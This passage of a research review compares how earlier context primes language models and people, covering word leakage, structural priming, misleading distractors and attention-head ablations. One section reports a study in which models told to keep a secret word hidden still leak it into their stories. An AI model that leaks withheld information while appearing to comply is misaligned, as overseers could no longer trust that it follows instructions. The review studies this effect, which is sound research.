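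A remark about a person may be evidence about that person, which could justify some leakage. Someone who likes yellow might, very slightly, be more likely to drive a school bus. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested this by making the remark and the question about different people, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models still leaked, and four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person.

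They found a similar pattern with gender stereotypes. After "Someone walked past a cosmetics store", or another scene containing something stereotypically female, 34.8 percent of the models' answers gave the person's gender as female, compared with 14.2 percent after a neutral sentence. In four base models, they also compared the probabilities of "she" and "he" as the next word. On a logarithmic scale, saying that the person walked past the shop moved the odds 81 percent as far as saying that the person shopped there. So most of the shift comes from the association, and a smaller part comes from what the text says about the person.

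How much a secret word leaks into a model's writing also seems to depend on how open-ended the task is, much as priming in BERT depends on the sentence. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave each of five leading models a secret word, told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a short story. The same model then saw two stories written with different secrets and had to pick the one that went with a given word. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 and DeepSeek V3.2 were right between 71 and about 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the task was to write short jokes instead, the five models scored between 46 and 55 percent. Opus had told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words, so those jokes could not show which of the 11 words it had been given.

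A joke of a dozen words also contains fewer clues than a story of 450, so five-paragraph essays, which were almost as long as the stories, are a better comparison. Only Llama 4 clearly leaked in the essays. This fits the idea that a prime has the most influence when many continuations are about equally good, though Holtzman and West did not measure constraint directly.

They also found something like interference. When they told the models to avoid every theme connected with the secret word, four of the five scored far below 50 percent because the stories had moved away from the word. When the word was "patience", Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at over ninety.

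It is less clear which models leak most. Holtzman and West found no leakage in Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but a score of 84 percent in one with 70 billion. Smilga compared four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The smallest generally leaked least, but the order of the others changed with the similarity measure. Smilga's examples suggest that a model can also score low because it ignores the context. The smallest model continued with a tree in the yard whatever colour the house in the prompt was.

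The effect of instruction tuning is also unsettled. Gonen and colleagues found more leakage in the instruction-tuned Llama models than in their base versions, and guessed that such training rewards less generic answers. But *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025), which looks at irrelevant emotional wording, reports 8 percent less leakage in the tuned version of a small Llama model.

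### Priming through training

In all these tests, the prime is still in the prompt when the model answers. Researchers can also train a model on a text, which changes its parameters, and then test it without that text in the prompt. Li recounts that Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen used this method for grammar in 2019. They trained models further on sentences with one structure and found that the models then predicted new sentences with the same structure better than before.

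Sun, Aksitov and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) did the same with facts in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR. They used 1,320 short texts, many of them false or bizarre, each containing one of 12 keywords. In one text, people most often associated joy with the colour vermilion. The researchers mixed a single text into a model's training 20 to 40 times, then had the model complete otherwise unrelated sentences on the same theme, in this case colour. After training on the joy text, the model wrote that polluted water is often a muddy brown "but it can also be vermilion". Completions on other themes, such as jobs or countries, changed much less.

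The priming score is the keyword's probability after training divided by its probability before, averaged over the test sentences. For a single sentence, the base-2 logarithm of this ratio is the drop in surprisal, measured in bits. A very rare word can become a hundred times more likely and still be rare, so a high score doesn't always mean the error is common.

The best predictor of priming was how unexpected the keyword had been in its text before training. Priming usually followed if the model had given the keyword a probability below about 1 in 1,000 (a surprisal of 10 bits), and there was very little priming at higher probabilities. This held for Google's PaLM 2 and Gemma and for Meta's Llama. The pattern was visible after only three presentations of a text, spaced 20 training steps apart. The link between surprise and priming was much weaker when Sun and colleagues put the texts in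 the prompt instead of training on them, so results from one kind of priming may not apply to the other.

Learning new facts can also make a model less accurate on facts it already knew. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model's accuracy on known facts that were not in its training set peaked at 93 percent, then fell by about 15 points as it learned new facts. When the researchers left out the new facts, accuracy stayed stable. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that such errors occur mainly within the same type of knowledge as the new facts, though some spread to other types. This resembles the limit that Sun and colleagues found between themes.

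Sun and colleagues found two ways to reduce priming while the model still learned the text. The first was to rewrite the text so that intermediate statements lead up to the surprising keyword. This cut the priming score by a median of 75 percent in PaLM 2 and 50 percent in the other two models. Because the rewriting changed how surprising the keyword was but kept the content, the result also supports a causal link between surprise and priming. The second was to discard the largest 8 percent of the changes training makes to the parameters, which cut the score in PaLM 2 by a median of 96 percent. They found this method by accident and do not know why it works.

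## Do people and models respond to primes in the same way?

Most of the experiments so far tested only models, and researchers relied on older studies or intuition for the human comparison. Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, gave the same words to people and models. They used repetition priming, where the prime is the target itself, and tested two groups of people and 15 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Seven were base models, which have only learned to predict text, and eight were instruction-tuned models, which developers had trained further to follow instructions.

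### Meeting the same word again

The first task was to classify nouns such as "tiger" and "bus" as living or nonliving. Each of 182 target words appeared four times in a long list, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words between appearances, a gap that Ren and Wang call the lag. The list and the answers stayed in the prompt, so when "tiger" came up again, an earlier line already paired it with "living".

They scored each response by how strongly the model preferred the right answer, and measured priming as the change since the word's first appearance:

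margin = log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

priming = margin at a later appearance − margin at the first appearance

A margin of zero means both answers are equally probable. Positive priming is facilitation and negative priming is interference. With natural logarithms, priming of 5 means the ratio of the two probabilities has grown about 150-fold.

In the second task, the model or person completed a sentence with many possible endings, such as "The boys were told not to ___", after encountering the target word ("fight") in other sentences. The table shows the change between the first and last measurements in each task.

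| | Base models | Instruction-tuned models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living or nonliving | +5.04 to +6.89 | −4.14 to +3.80 | 648 → 539 milliseconds |
| Completing a sentence | +2.11 to +4.12 | +0.61 to +1.85 | 11.2% → 41.7% gave the target |
| Effect of a longer lag | None measurable | Less priming in most models | Less priming |

All seven base models benefited strongly from the primes at every lag. In the first task, six of the eight instruction-tuned models benefited less, and the other two did worse with primes, Mistral 7B by 1.63 and the largest Qwen2.5 model by 4.14. The benefit shrank significantly with lag in six of the tuned models, or five after correcting for the number of tests. People also benefited less at longer lags, but the primes never made them do worse. Ren and Wang conclude that people fall between the two kinds of model.

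The evidence for interference is more limited than this summary implies, because it comes from two models in one task, and both gained in the sentence task. Among the tuned Qwen2.5 models, priming in the first task fell steadily as size increased, from +3.78 at 1.5 billion parameters to −4.14 at 14 billion. But Phi-4, which also has 14 billion parameters, gained more than any other tuned model.

Ren and Wang then replaced the earlier answers in the list with "..." and left the words in place. Priming became negative on average in all eight tuned models, although the largest Qwen2.5 model still gained at the two shortest lags. In the base models, it fell to an average of +0.70, about 15 percent of its former size, so these models had mostly been reusing answers from the list. Ren and Wang take the remaining gain as a sign that base models react automatically to a repeated word. In six of the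 seven base models, this gain was between 18 and 26 percent smaller at a lag of 15 than at a lag of 1. Base models may therefore resemble people more than the main result implies, because copying the answer may have hidden the effect of distance.

In the last test, Ren and Wang disabled attention heads, the components that copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. They chose the ten heads whose attention to earlier appearances of a word best predicted priming. Disabling these heads cut priming from 6.89 to 2.62 in the base version of LLaMA 3 and from 5.52 to 1.84 in the base version of Qwen2.5 7B. Disabling ten random heads reduced it only to 6.12 and 5.21. In the tuned versions of the same two models, disabling the selected heads hardly changed priming. That could mean that tuned models depend less on looking up the earlier word. It could also mean that the ranking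 missed the heads that matter, because attention to earlier appearances barely predicted priming in tuned models.

Ren and Wang call base models automatic and tuned models controlled, after psychologists' distinction between fast, involuntary processing and slower processing that takes attention. Their data do not establish that the tuned models' processing is controlled. Ren and Wang say that further training may have given these models a general tendency to avoid repetition. The tuned models also received the list in a chat format and the base models did not, which could account for some of the difference.

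### How far the human comparison goes

In the first experiment, forty people classified only ten of the 182 words. Ren and Wang do not report how much faster people became on words they had not seen before, so part of the 109-millisecond gain may come from practice at the task. But practice can't explain why the benefit shrank with lag, since a longer lag gives people more practice between appearances. The sentence task, with 38 other people, is better evidence because it measured which word they produced. They gave the target 11.2 percent of the time without any exposure, 28.4 percent after one exposure, and still 19.8 percent at the longest lag.

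Response times in milliseconds can't be converted into log probabilities, so Ren and Wang compare only whether repetition helps or harms and whether its influence fades. Even this comparison can depend on what the experimenter measures. People's response times showed a clear effect of lag, but their accuracy did not, probably because it was already close to 100 percent. A comparison based only on accuracy would therefore have made people's results look like those of base models.

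Word frequency affected priming in people but not in the models, a difference that doesn't depend on the units used to measure priming. Repetition sped people up by 131 milliseconds on rare words and 87 on common ones.

### Reusing a sentence form

In structural priming, people reuse a sentence form they have just heard or read, for example by choosing "the woman gave the man the book" over "the woman gave the book to the man". *Structural Persistence in Language Models* (Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues, 2022) describes two explanations for this in people. The form may stay active in memory for a short time, or the speaker may learn a little from each sentence about how common the form is.

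Researchers can prime a model by training it further, which is the equivalent of teaching, or by putting the prime in the prompt, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Prasad and colleagues used the first method in 2019, training models further on one structure. Sinclair and colleagues used the second and found that models gave a sentence a higher probability when it followed another with the same structure. The effect was weak when the two sentences had little in common and stronger when they shared words.

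In *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024) report that rarer elements in the prime produce stronger priming in language models, as they do in human experiments. The 2024 thesis *Finding Structure in Language Models* reports that the particular words in a sentence strongly influence which structure a model predicts.

These studies measured the probability of sentences that the researchers had written. A model might assign a slightly higher probability to a form but still rarely produce it, because it has many other ways to continue. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) therefore let seven base models finish sentences freely. After a prime such as "The princess gave a book to the man", the model continued an opening such as "The student sent the". A classifier sorted the completions into the form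 with "to" or "for", the form with two objects ("sent the teacher a letter"), and everything else. The table averages the rates for the seven models.

| Text before the opening | Form with "to" or "for" | Form with two objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| A sentence with neither form | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| A sentence with the other form | 19.9% | 4.3% |
| An unrelated sentence with the same form | 27.3% | 9.0% |
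| The same form, with a shared noun | 33.3% | 21.2% |

The third row is the most important control. More than half of the rise in the "to" or "for" form, from 9 to 27 percent, also occurred after a sentence with the other form. That part may come from reading about any kind of giving or sending. Only the difference between the third and fourth rows is clearly due to the form itself.

Pucci and colleagues express the size of such differences as Cohen's *h*, which compares two proportions:

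h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Compared with no prime, an unrelated prime of the same form had an effect of 0.38 to 0.57 on the "to" or "for" form and 0.15 to 0.47 on the two-object form. Compared with a prime of the other form, the effects were only 0.09 to 0.26 and 0.12 to 0.28, respectively. A shared noun added another 0.27 to 0.47 for the two-object form. Sharing a noun both connects the two sentences and repeats a word, so the experiment can't separate the effect of coherence from that of repetition.

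The classifier agreed with human annotators on 86 to 90 percent of the completions they checked, but it was worse at recognizing the two forms of interest. For one model, only half of the completions that the classifier labelled as the "to" or "for" form had that form. Pucci and colleagues repeated the analysis on 2,700 hand-labelled completions from three models. All six differences from the unprimed baseline were in the expected direction, but only one was significant. With 100 completions per condition, this check could miss a small effect.

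The rarer two-object form gained more in relative terms, as it does in people. It roughly doubled between the third and fourth rows, while the other form rose by about a third. But nobody asked people to complete the same sentences. Pucci and colleagues cite other recent work in which the same item could prime models and people in different directions. Models matched people less well when prime and target shared small words such as "the" and "to", which may mean that repetition affects models more than it affects people.

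*Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) directly compared sixteen models' replies with human replies to the same turns in real conversations. The models' replies shared more grammatical structure with the preceding turn than the human replies did. Some overlap occurs by chance, especially in long replies, which contain more structures. To account for this, the study also compared each model's reply with a turn from an unrelated conversation. After this adjustment, the models did not reuse structure more than people did.

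### Do misleading words affect people?

The closest human experiment suggests that misprimes can mislead people, though Kassner and Schütze assumed that a person would ignore them. In *Remembering Mistaken for Knowing* (1993), Kelley and Lindsay had people read a list of words before a general-knowledge test. If the list included a plausible wrong answer to one of the questions, people gave that answer more often, more quickly and with more confidence. They seem to have mistaken the ease with which the words came to mind for knowledge. However, many of them may not have known the right answer in the first place, whereas Kassner and Schütze used only facts that BERT had already got right. People might therefore still ignore a misprime when they know the answer.

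People also overlook wrong words inside a question. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. According to *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), early or smaller language models often gave the same answer.

People are more likely to miss a wrong word in a question when it is close in meaning to the right one. In an example from *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023), people notice the error less often when a question calls Snoopy, the cartoon dog, a cat than when it calls him a mouse. The researchers gave ChatGPT and another chatbot, Vicuna, 54 such questions from an earlier human study and told them to answer "wrong" if they spotted an error. ChatGPT reported more errors when the question contained a closely related wrong word than when the question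 was sound, so it caught at least some of the errors.

*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) tested people and models on similar questions, including one about who designed the Sagrada Familia "located in Madrid", though the church is in Barcelona. A late version of GPT-3 overlooked the error in 72 percent of the questions. Answering "Gaudí" isn't always a sign of being fooled, because a helpful person might notice the error and answer anyway. The Moses illusion also differs from a misprime because the person answers the question that the speaker probably meant, whereas BERT gave a wrong answer to a clear question.

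### Brain responses and reading times

Brain recordings show that people respond differently to a wrong word when it is related to the expected one. About 400 milliseconds after a word appears, electrodes on the scalp pick up a negative voltage called the N400, which is larger for words that fit the context badly. In 1999, Federmeier and Kutas had people read about someone planting rows of palms, pines or tulips to make a hotel look like a tropical resort. Pines and tulips are both wrong, but "pines" produced a smaller N400 because pines are more like palms. The language models that Michaelov and Bergen tested showed the same pattern. They gave "tail", which is related to "dog", a higher probability than "tyre" as something to walk in the park.

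BERT's trouble with "not" has a human parallel. In 1983, Fischler and colleagues found that "bird" produced a small N400 brain response in the false sentence "A robin is not a bird", while "tree" produced a large one in the true sentence "A robin is not a tree". The early response followed the association between the words, not the truth of the sentence, although people could still judge the sentence correctly. In 2008, Nieuwland and Kuperberg found that the response does follow truth when the negation is natural in its context. People have time to correct a first reaction before answering, but BERT's most probable word is its answer, so an association that would show up in people only as a small N400 can become an error in BERT.

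*When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares people and models more closely, using the same Dutch texts for both. In one text, Megan eats a yellow pear but does not eat a green apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. The word "again" makes no sense, since she has not eaten one before. Earlier eye-tracking experiments found what psychologists call a coherence illusion, in which people read such endings more easily when the text had mentioned an apple than when it had mentioned only pears.

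The misleading mention also lowered the surprisal of "apple" in all ten models that Takmaz and colleagues tested, including both small models trained on Dutch and larger multilingual ones. In the two models that they compared with the eye-tracking data, reading times were longer when the critical word had higher surprisal. These results are the best evidence that a distractor can influence people and models in the same direction on the same items.

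This result is weaker evidence that people or models mistake the text for a coherent one. The word "apple" is repeated in the misleading version but new in the version with only pears. Ordinary repetition priming could therefore make "apple" easier for people to read and more probable for a model, whether or not "again" seems to make sense. People's judgements of whether a text is acceptable would be a better test, but the misleading word raised those in only one of the experiments.

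Models respond less like people to other illusions. *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (2023) tested four models on three kinds of flawed sentence that people tend to accept. None of the models consistently showed the human pattern. One possible reason is that these illusions depend on how people combine the words in a sentence, while the Dutch texts already contain the tempting word.

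### Irrelevant details in arithmetic problems

Researchers often test models by adding an irrelevant fact to an arithmetic problem, and teachers have long given children similar problems. *Extraneous information and extra steps in arithmetic word problems* (Muth, 1992) found that extra information made 140 American eighth graders less accurate. The review *Word problems* attributes such errors to a belief that every number in a problem must be used. That belief is reasonable at school, where most problems contain only the numbers a student needs.

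A larger study appears to contradict this. Hickendorff (2021), in *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems*, gave 444 Dutch pupils in grades three to six problems with and without an irrelevant number. In one problem, 684 contestants "from 10 different countries" start a cycling race, 248 drop out, and pupils must work out how many finish. Hickendorff found that the extra number had no significant effect and suggests that Dutch pupils may be used to varied, realistic problems.

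The extra number probably lowered scores slightly. They fell from 48.8 to 45.0 percent on one-step problems and from 35.6 to 32.2 percent on two-step problems, and they were lower in every grade for both types. Hickendorff's test was not very sensitive, because it had to allow for large differences in difficulty among a small number of problems. A similar analysis found no significant difference between one-step and two-step problems, even though pupils scored 13 points lower on the two-step ones.

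In *Can Language Models Rival Mathematics Students?*, Nikolaiev, Stathopoulos and Teufel (2024) gave the same 25 combinatorics problems to four models and to 35 Ukrainian students aged 13 to 18 who had taken part in mathematics competitions. Each problem came in five forms, one of which added an irrelevant sentence, for example that the girls dividing some pearls can hold their breath for 8 to 10 minutes. The human scores below come from the best five students in each group of seven.

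| | Ordinary problem | With an irrelevant sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 78% | 64% | −14 points |
| GPT-4 | 82% | 77% | −5 points |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 54% | 50% | −4 points |
| Mixtral | 42% | 26% | −16 points |
| LLaMA-2 | 22% | 15% | −7 points |

Nikolaiev and colleagues conclude that changes to the wording affected GPT-4 but not the students, but their results for adding irrelevant sentences don't support this. The students' score fell almost three times as far as GPT-4's, and neither drop was statistically significant. GPT-4's significant differences were between its 94 percent score on a version in formal mathematical language and its scores on three of the other versions. The students also worked from Ukrainian translations, which could have made some problems easier or harder.

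People and models could still differ on individual problems. In a story about a knight who travels between towns, GPT-4 multiplied the 15 possible routes by an irrelevant choice of seven horses and answered 105. It failed on all five attempts, while all five students solved the problem.

People did much better than models when the problem was faulty. In *Exploring the Compositional Deficiency of Large Language Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2024) altered problems so that they had no valid answer, for instance by giving an equilateral triangle an impossible height. Forty-three university students scored 97.6 percent on the original problems and 83.8 percent on the faulty ones. GPT-4 fell from 70 to 36 percent, and the best model at the time, the web version of OpenAI's o1-preview, fell from 87.5 to 67.7 percent. Each student saw only one faulty problem, so the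 human score on those problems is based on 43 answers. The human advantage may not apply to distractors, because a reader has to notice the flaw in a faulty problem but only has to ignore an irrelevant sentence.

### Comparisons that are still missing

No published experiment seems to have given people the misprimed questions that Kassner and Schütze used on BERT, or the large sets of arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences that researchers use to test models. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models with distractors and other burdens. It predicts, based on earlier psychology experiments, that people would become slower and less accurate as the number of distractors grows, but it leaves testing this to future work.

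New human data would also help to settle whether a model makes an error for the same reason as a person, or has learned from its training text which errors people make. Research on visual illusions shows that a model can predict how context misleads people while being much less misled itself. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) used data from 256 people on ten types of illusion, such as lines that look unequal because of what surrounds them. It measured how much more often each person or model erred when the surroundings were misleading than when they were helpful. For three recent models, this effect was 1 percent (Opus), 8 percent (Sol) and 20 percent (Gemini) of its size in people. When the same models were asked to estimate how people would answer, their estimates showed 65 to 85 percent of the human effect. Telling Gemini to answer as a young adult raised its own effect from 20 to 84 percent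 of the human one.

Words may work differently from pictures, but famous trick questions have the same problem. A model may answer the Moses question correctly because it has read about the illusion, or incorrectly because it is imitating people who fell for it. New questions would avoid this.

A fair human version of the misprime test would first establish which facts each participant knows, as Kassner and Schütze did for BERT. It would then show the wrong word before some questions about those facts and a random word before others. Participants would also need a time limit, because otherwise they could correct their first reaction before answering, which BERT could not do.

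## What happens inside a model when earlier words affect its answer?

The experiments described so far compare a model's input with its output. Since 2025, several teams have also examined the steps between the two, mostly with factual questions that follow a short irrelevant text. They have found that a word gets a higher score merely because it appeared in the prompt and, separately, that an irrelevant sentence can lower the score of the correct answer. Disabling a small share of a model's attention heads reduces the damage, but the teams disagree about which heads matter.

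### How earlier words reach the answer

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for every token in its input. At first this vector represents only the token itself. Each layer of the model then adds information to every vector, using attention heads and feed-forward networks. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones, while feed-forward networks work on one position at a time and add information associated with what is already there. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to compute logits, which are scores for each possible next token. In "Computers are useful. The capital of Germany is", anything that "Computers" or "Germany" contributes to the answer therefore has to reach the final "is".

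Each head gives every position it can draw on a weight, and the weights add up to one. Its output at the last position is a weighted sum:

output = Σₚ (weight of position p) × (information taken from position p)

An attention head that gives more weight to one word must give less to others. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which most of these studies use, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 in total.

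Researchers already knew of one kind of copying, called induction, in which a model predicts that a repeated token will be followed by whatever followed it last time. If the prompt contains the nonsense string "Category 40 ids node struction" and later repeats "Category 40 ids node", the model predicts "struction". Contextual entrainment doesn't need this match between earlier and later text, because a token's score rises merely because the token appeared earlier in the prompt. For example, the prompt "Calculator. The capital of Germany is" raises the score of "Calculator", even though the question repeats nothing that came before it.

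### How much an earlier word gains

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) coined the term "contextual entrainment" in *Llama See, Llama Do*. They took facts from 15 relations, such as the capitals of countries and the colours of fruit, and put a short text before each question. They then compared the logits of the correct answer and the distracting token with and without that text. In their averages for Llama-3.1-8B below, "related" means a true statement of the same kind about something else, such as the colour of bananas before a question about mangoes.

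| Text before the question | Logit of distracting token | Its probability | Logit of correct answer | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related statement | 8.94 → 13.02 | 0.5% → 3% | 16.72 → 17.47 | 39% → 47% |
| Irrelevant statement | 3.05 → 7.96 | 0.008% → 0.25% | 16.68 → 15.45 | 38% → 35% |
| One random word | 3.19 → 7.19 | 0.03% → 0.35% | 16.69 → 15.52 | 38% → 34% |

The distracting token's logit rose by between 4 and 5 points in all three cases, and it also rose in the four other models tested. A gain of 4 makes a token about 55 times more likely relative to any token whose logit stays the same. But after an irrelevant statement or a random word, the distracting token started so low that its probability was still below 1 percent on average. Entrainment of this size would rarely be enough to produce a wrong answer.

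Niu and colleagues describe the effect as applying to any token in the context. But they measured only one token per text, either the random word or the word that completes the inserted statement. Their averages also don't show that the effect holds for every token.

Related statements raised the score of the correct answer in all five models, probably because they show what kind of answer the question needs. Llama's top suggestions for "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football", but shifted to "Spanish" and similar words after a statement that the primary language in Russia is Russian. Irrelevant statements and random words usually lowered the correct answer's score. The one exception was in the instruction-tuned Llama, where irrelevant statements raised it by 0.11, although random words lowered it by 0.95.

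False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. Before a question about which continent Greece is on, "Japan is in Africa" pushed the model toward "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" pushed it toward "Asia". The false statement was about a different country, so it did not contradict the answer to the question. Other researchers use "counterfactual" to mean a false statement about the subject of the question, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich", which gives the model a direct reason to answer "Munich".

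With this second kind of false statement, larger models were much less affected. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured the effect in seven Cerebras-GPT models, a family of openly available models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. The false answer gained 9.69 points in the smallest model and 2.30 in the largest. For a random word the trend went the other way, from 0.82 to 1.97. They fitted both trends with a power law:

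gain = a × Nᵇ

Here N is the number of parameters, and *b* was −0.33 for false statements and +0.22 for random words. In a model ten times larger, a false statement would therefore have about half the effect, but a random word would have 1.6 times the effect. The Pythia models showed trends in the same directions. A plausible explanation is that larger models copy more readily but are also better at rejecting claims that conflict with what they have learned. The study did not examine the models' internals to test this.

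Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found a different trend when they measured the probability that a model repeats the whole inserted sentence. Among models with up to 72 billion parameters, larger models were less likely to repeat true statements but slightly more likely to repeat false ones. So whether larger models resist false statements better seems to depend on whether researchers score one word or the whole sentence, and perhaps on which models they test.

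### Finding the heads and switching them off

To find out which heads cause entrainment, Niu and colleagues needed to switch off combinations of heads, because one head can take over when another stops working. But 1,024 heads have 2¹⁰²⁴ combinations, far too many to try. They instead gave every head a switch and let an optimization procedure learn which switches to turn off. The model's own parameters stayed fixed. The procedure minimizes a quantity of this form:

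loss = (logit of distracting token − logit of correct answer) + λ × (expected share of heads switched off)

The first part rewards a wide gap between the two answers, and the second, weighted by λ, penalizes switching off more heads than necessary. An on-off switch can't be adjusted in small steps, so the procedure adjusts the probability that each head is off. Each round draws a random setting of the switches from these probabilities, then shifts the probabilities to lower the loss. Niu and colleagues learned a separate set of switches, called a mask, for each relation and tested it on examples they had left out of the search.

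For country capitals, the search selected 36 heads. The table shows the test results with and without a distracting text.

| | All heads, no distractor | All heads, distractor | 36 heads off, no distractor | 36 heads off, distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of correct answer | 19.51 | 20.68 | 19.49 | 21.21 |
| Logit of distracting token | 8.75 | 12.99 | 7.87 | 8.01 |
| Gap | 10.76 | 7.69 | 11.62 | 13.20 |
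| Average rank of correct answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average rank of distracting token | 1,756.7 | 37.5 | 1,707.3 | 1,289.6 |

The distractor raised the distracting token's score by 4.24 with all heads working, but by only 0.14 with the 36 heads off, so these heads were necessary for nearly the whole effect. The correct answer had an average rank of 1.00 throughout, so the distractor caused no errors on this test for the intervention to fix. The experiment shows that a few heads control how far the distracting token rises among the alternatives, but not that disabling them makes answers more accurate.

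One example suggests that the heads do more than copy words. After "The capital city of Germany is Moscow", the model ranked "Berlin" second and "Moscow" fourth as the capital of Nigeria. "Berlin" is not in the prompt, so its high rank must have come from its association with Germany, which looks more like semantic priming than entrainment. Switching off the 36 heads removed most of this effect, moving "Berlin" to 53rd place. "Moscow" fell to 68th.

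Niu and colleagues conclude that disabling the heads does little harm to the model's other abilities. On arithmetic, spelling correction and translation, top-three accuracy (how often the right answer is among the model's top three) fell by at most 3 percentage points. Their results for other kinds of fact are harder to trust, because the published top-three and top-ten accuracies with the heads off are identical for each of the 15 relations. This is probably a mistake in the table.

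### Does each kind of fact have its own heads?

The searches on the 15 relations produced different sets of 30 to 110 heads. Niu and colleagues concluded that entrainment heads are specific to a relation and that the model has no general set, but two results in their appendices weaken this conclusion.

The search finds a different set of attention heads each time it is run. Five more runs on country capitals found sets of 60 to 96 heads. For any two of these runs, the heads found by both made up only 32 to 55 percent of the heads found by either. That is far more overlap than chance would produce, but two sets can still differ a lot even when the relation is the same. Switching off the heads found for country capitals also widened the gap in all 14 other relations. On average, the effect was about half as large as that of switching off the heads found for the relation itself, with a range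 from a quarter to nearly all.

Liu and Chu were the first to isolate a set of attention heads shared across relations. They learned a mask for each of 16 relations and kept the heads that at least eight of the masks had switched off, which were 2 to 4 percent of all heads. They tested six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Without any intervention, putting a sentence in the prompt raised that sentence's average log probability per token by 2.02. Disabling the shared heads cut this increase by about half, to 1.11, and disabling the heads found for the particular relation removed nearly all of it, leaving 0.05. Disabling the same number of random heads made almost no difference.

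Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested how well heads found on one relation work on another. They used 19 relations in four families: associations such as country and capital, attributes such as colour, parts and wholes, and categories such as "a sparrow is a kind of bird". Every distractor was a true statement of the same type as the question, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". For each relation, they used a learned mask to rank Llama-3.1-8B's heads and took the top 80, or 8 percent. They then switched off those 80 heads and tested the model on each of the 19 relations.

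Distractors do more damage in some relations than in others, so the raw gain in the gap is not a fair comparison. Zheng and Shi therefore divide the gain by the damage:

normalized recovery = (gap with heads off − gap with heads on) ÷ (gap without distractor − gap with distractor)

Both gaps in the numerator are measured with the distractor present. A value of 1 means that switching off the heads restored the gap to its size without the distractor. In the capitals experiment by Niu and colleagues, for example, the distractor narrowed the gap by 10.76 − 7.69 = 3.07, and switching off the heads widened it by 13.20 − 7.69 = 5.51. The normalized recovery is 5.51 ÷ 3.07 ≈ 1.8, so the gap became wider than it was without the distractor.

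Zheng and Shi included only cases where the model initially preferred the correct answer and the distractor narrowed the gap by at least 0.5. This left 1,722 of 2,280 test cases. The last column below compares each result with the average for the same target relation, because some relations are easier to repair than others.

| Where the 80 heads came from | Normalized recovery | Difference from target's average |
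|---|---|---|
| The same relation | 1.40 | +0.51 |
| Another relation in the same family | 0.96 | +0.07 |
| A relation in a different family | 0.84 | −0.05 |

The bottom row is the best evidence for shared heads. Heads found on one kind of fact, such as capitals, undid 84 percent of the damage in unrelated kinds, while random sets of heads did not help. The top row shows that searching on the right relation still gives a clear advantage. Searching on a relation from the same family gives a much smaller advantage of 0.12, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.003 to 0.236, which barely excludes zero.

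A search on a mixture of all the relations did slightly better than the searches on single relations, with an average recovery of 1.46. Of the 80 heads it selected, 75 also appeared in at least one single-relation set. Zheng and Shi conclude that each search finds a common core of heads, plus some suited to the family and the relation. When they removed all 80 shared heads from the list for a family and used the next 80 on that list, recovery fell from 1.31 to 0.96. They emphasize the fall, but a set containing none of the main shared heads could still undo almost all the damage, so the model must have a lot of redundancy.

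Values above 1 also suggest that setting a head's output to zero does more than remove the distractor's influence. In a gentler test on 100 cases, Zheng and Shi replaced the shared heads' outputs at the answer position with their outputs for the same question without a distractor. This undid 60 percent of the damage, compared with 6.5 percent for heads that the searches had rarely selected. The 60 percent figure is probably a better estimate of how much of the damage passes through the shared heads at that position.

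The shared heads were also safer to disable. On questions without a distractor, the correct answer was among the model's top three predictions 82.9 percent of the time with all heads on and 84.1 percent with the shared heads off. Disabling heads found on a single relation gave an average of 78.5 percent, and disabling those found on country capitals gave 72.3 percent. Disabling the country-capital heads cut accuracy on naming the constellation a star belongs to from 85.6 to 41.7 percent. On a set of tasks that require the model to use examples in the prompt, disabling the shared heads lowered overall top-ten accuracy from 66.9 to 61.0 percent. The largest loss was on learning made-up labels, while spelling correction and translation were unaffected. Zheng and Shi repeated the main analyses on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B and found the same general pattern.

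### Why the correct answer loses support

Entrainment explains why a distracting token's logit rises, but not why the correct answer's logit falls after an irrelevant sentence. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja and colleagues tried to trace that drop in five base models of up to 8 billion parameters. They illustrate the problem with the prompt "The capital of Germany is".

| Kind of text | Text before the question | Change in logit of "Berlin" |
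|---|---|---|
| States the answer | Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| Related | The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Random | Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Irrelevant, short | Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
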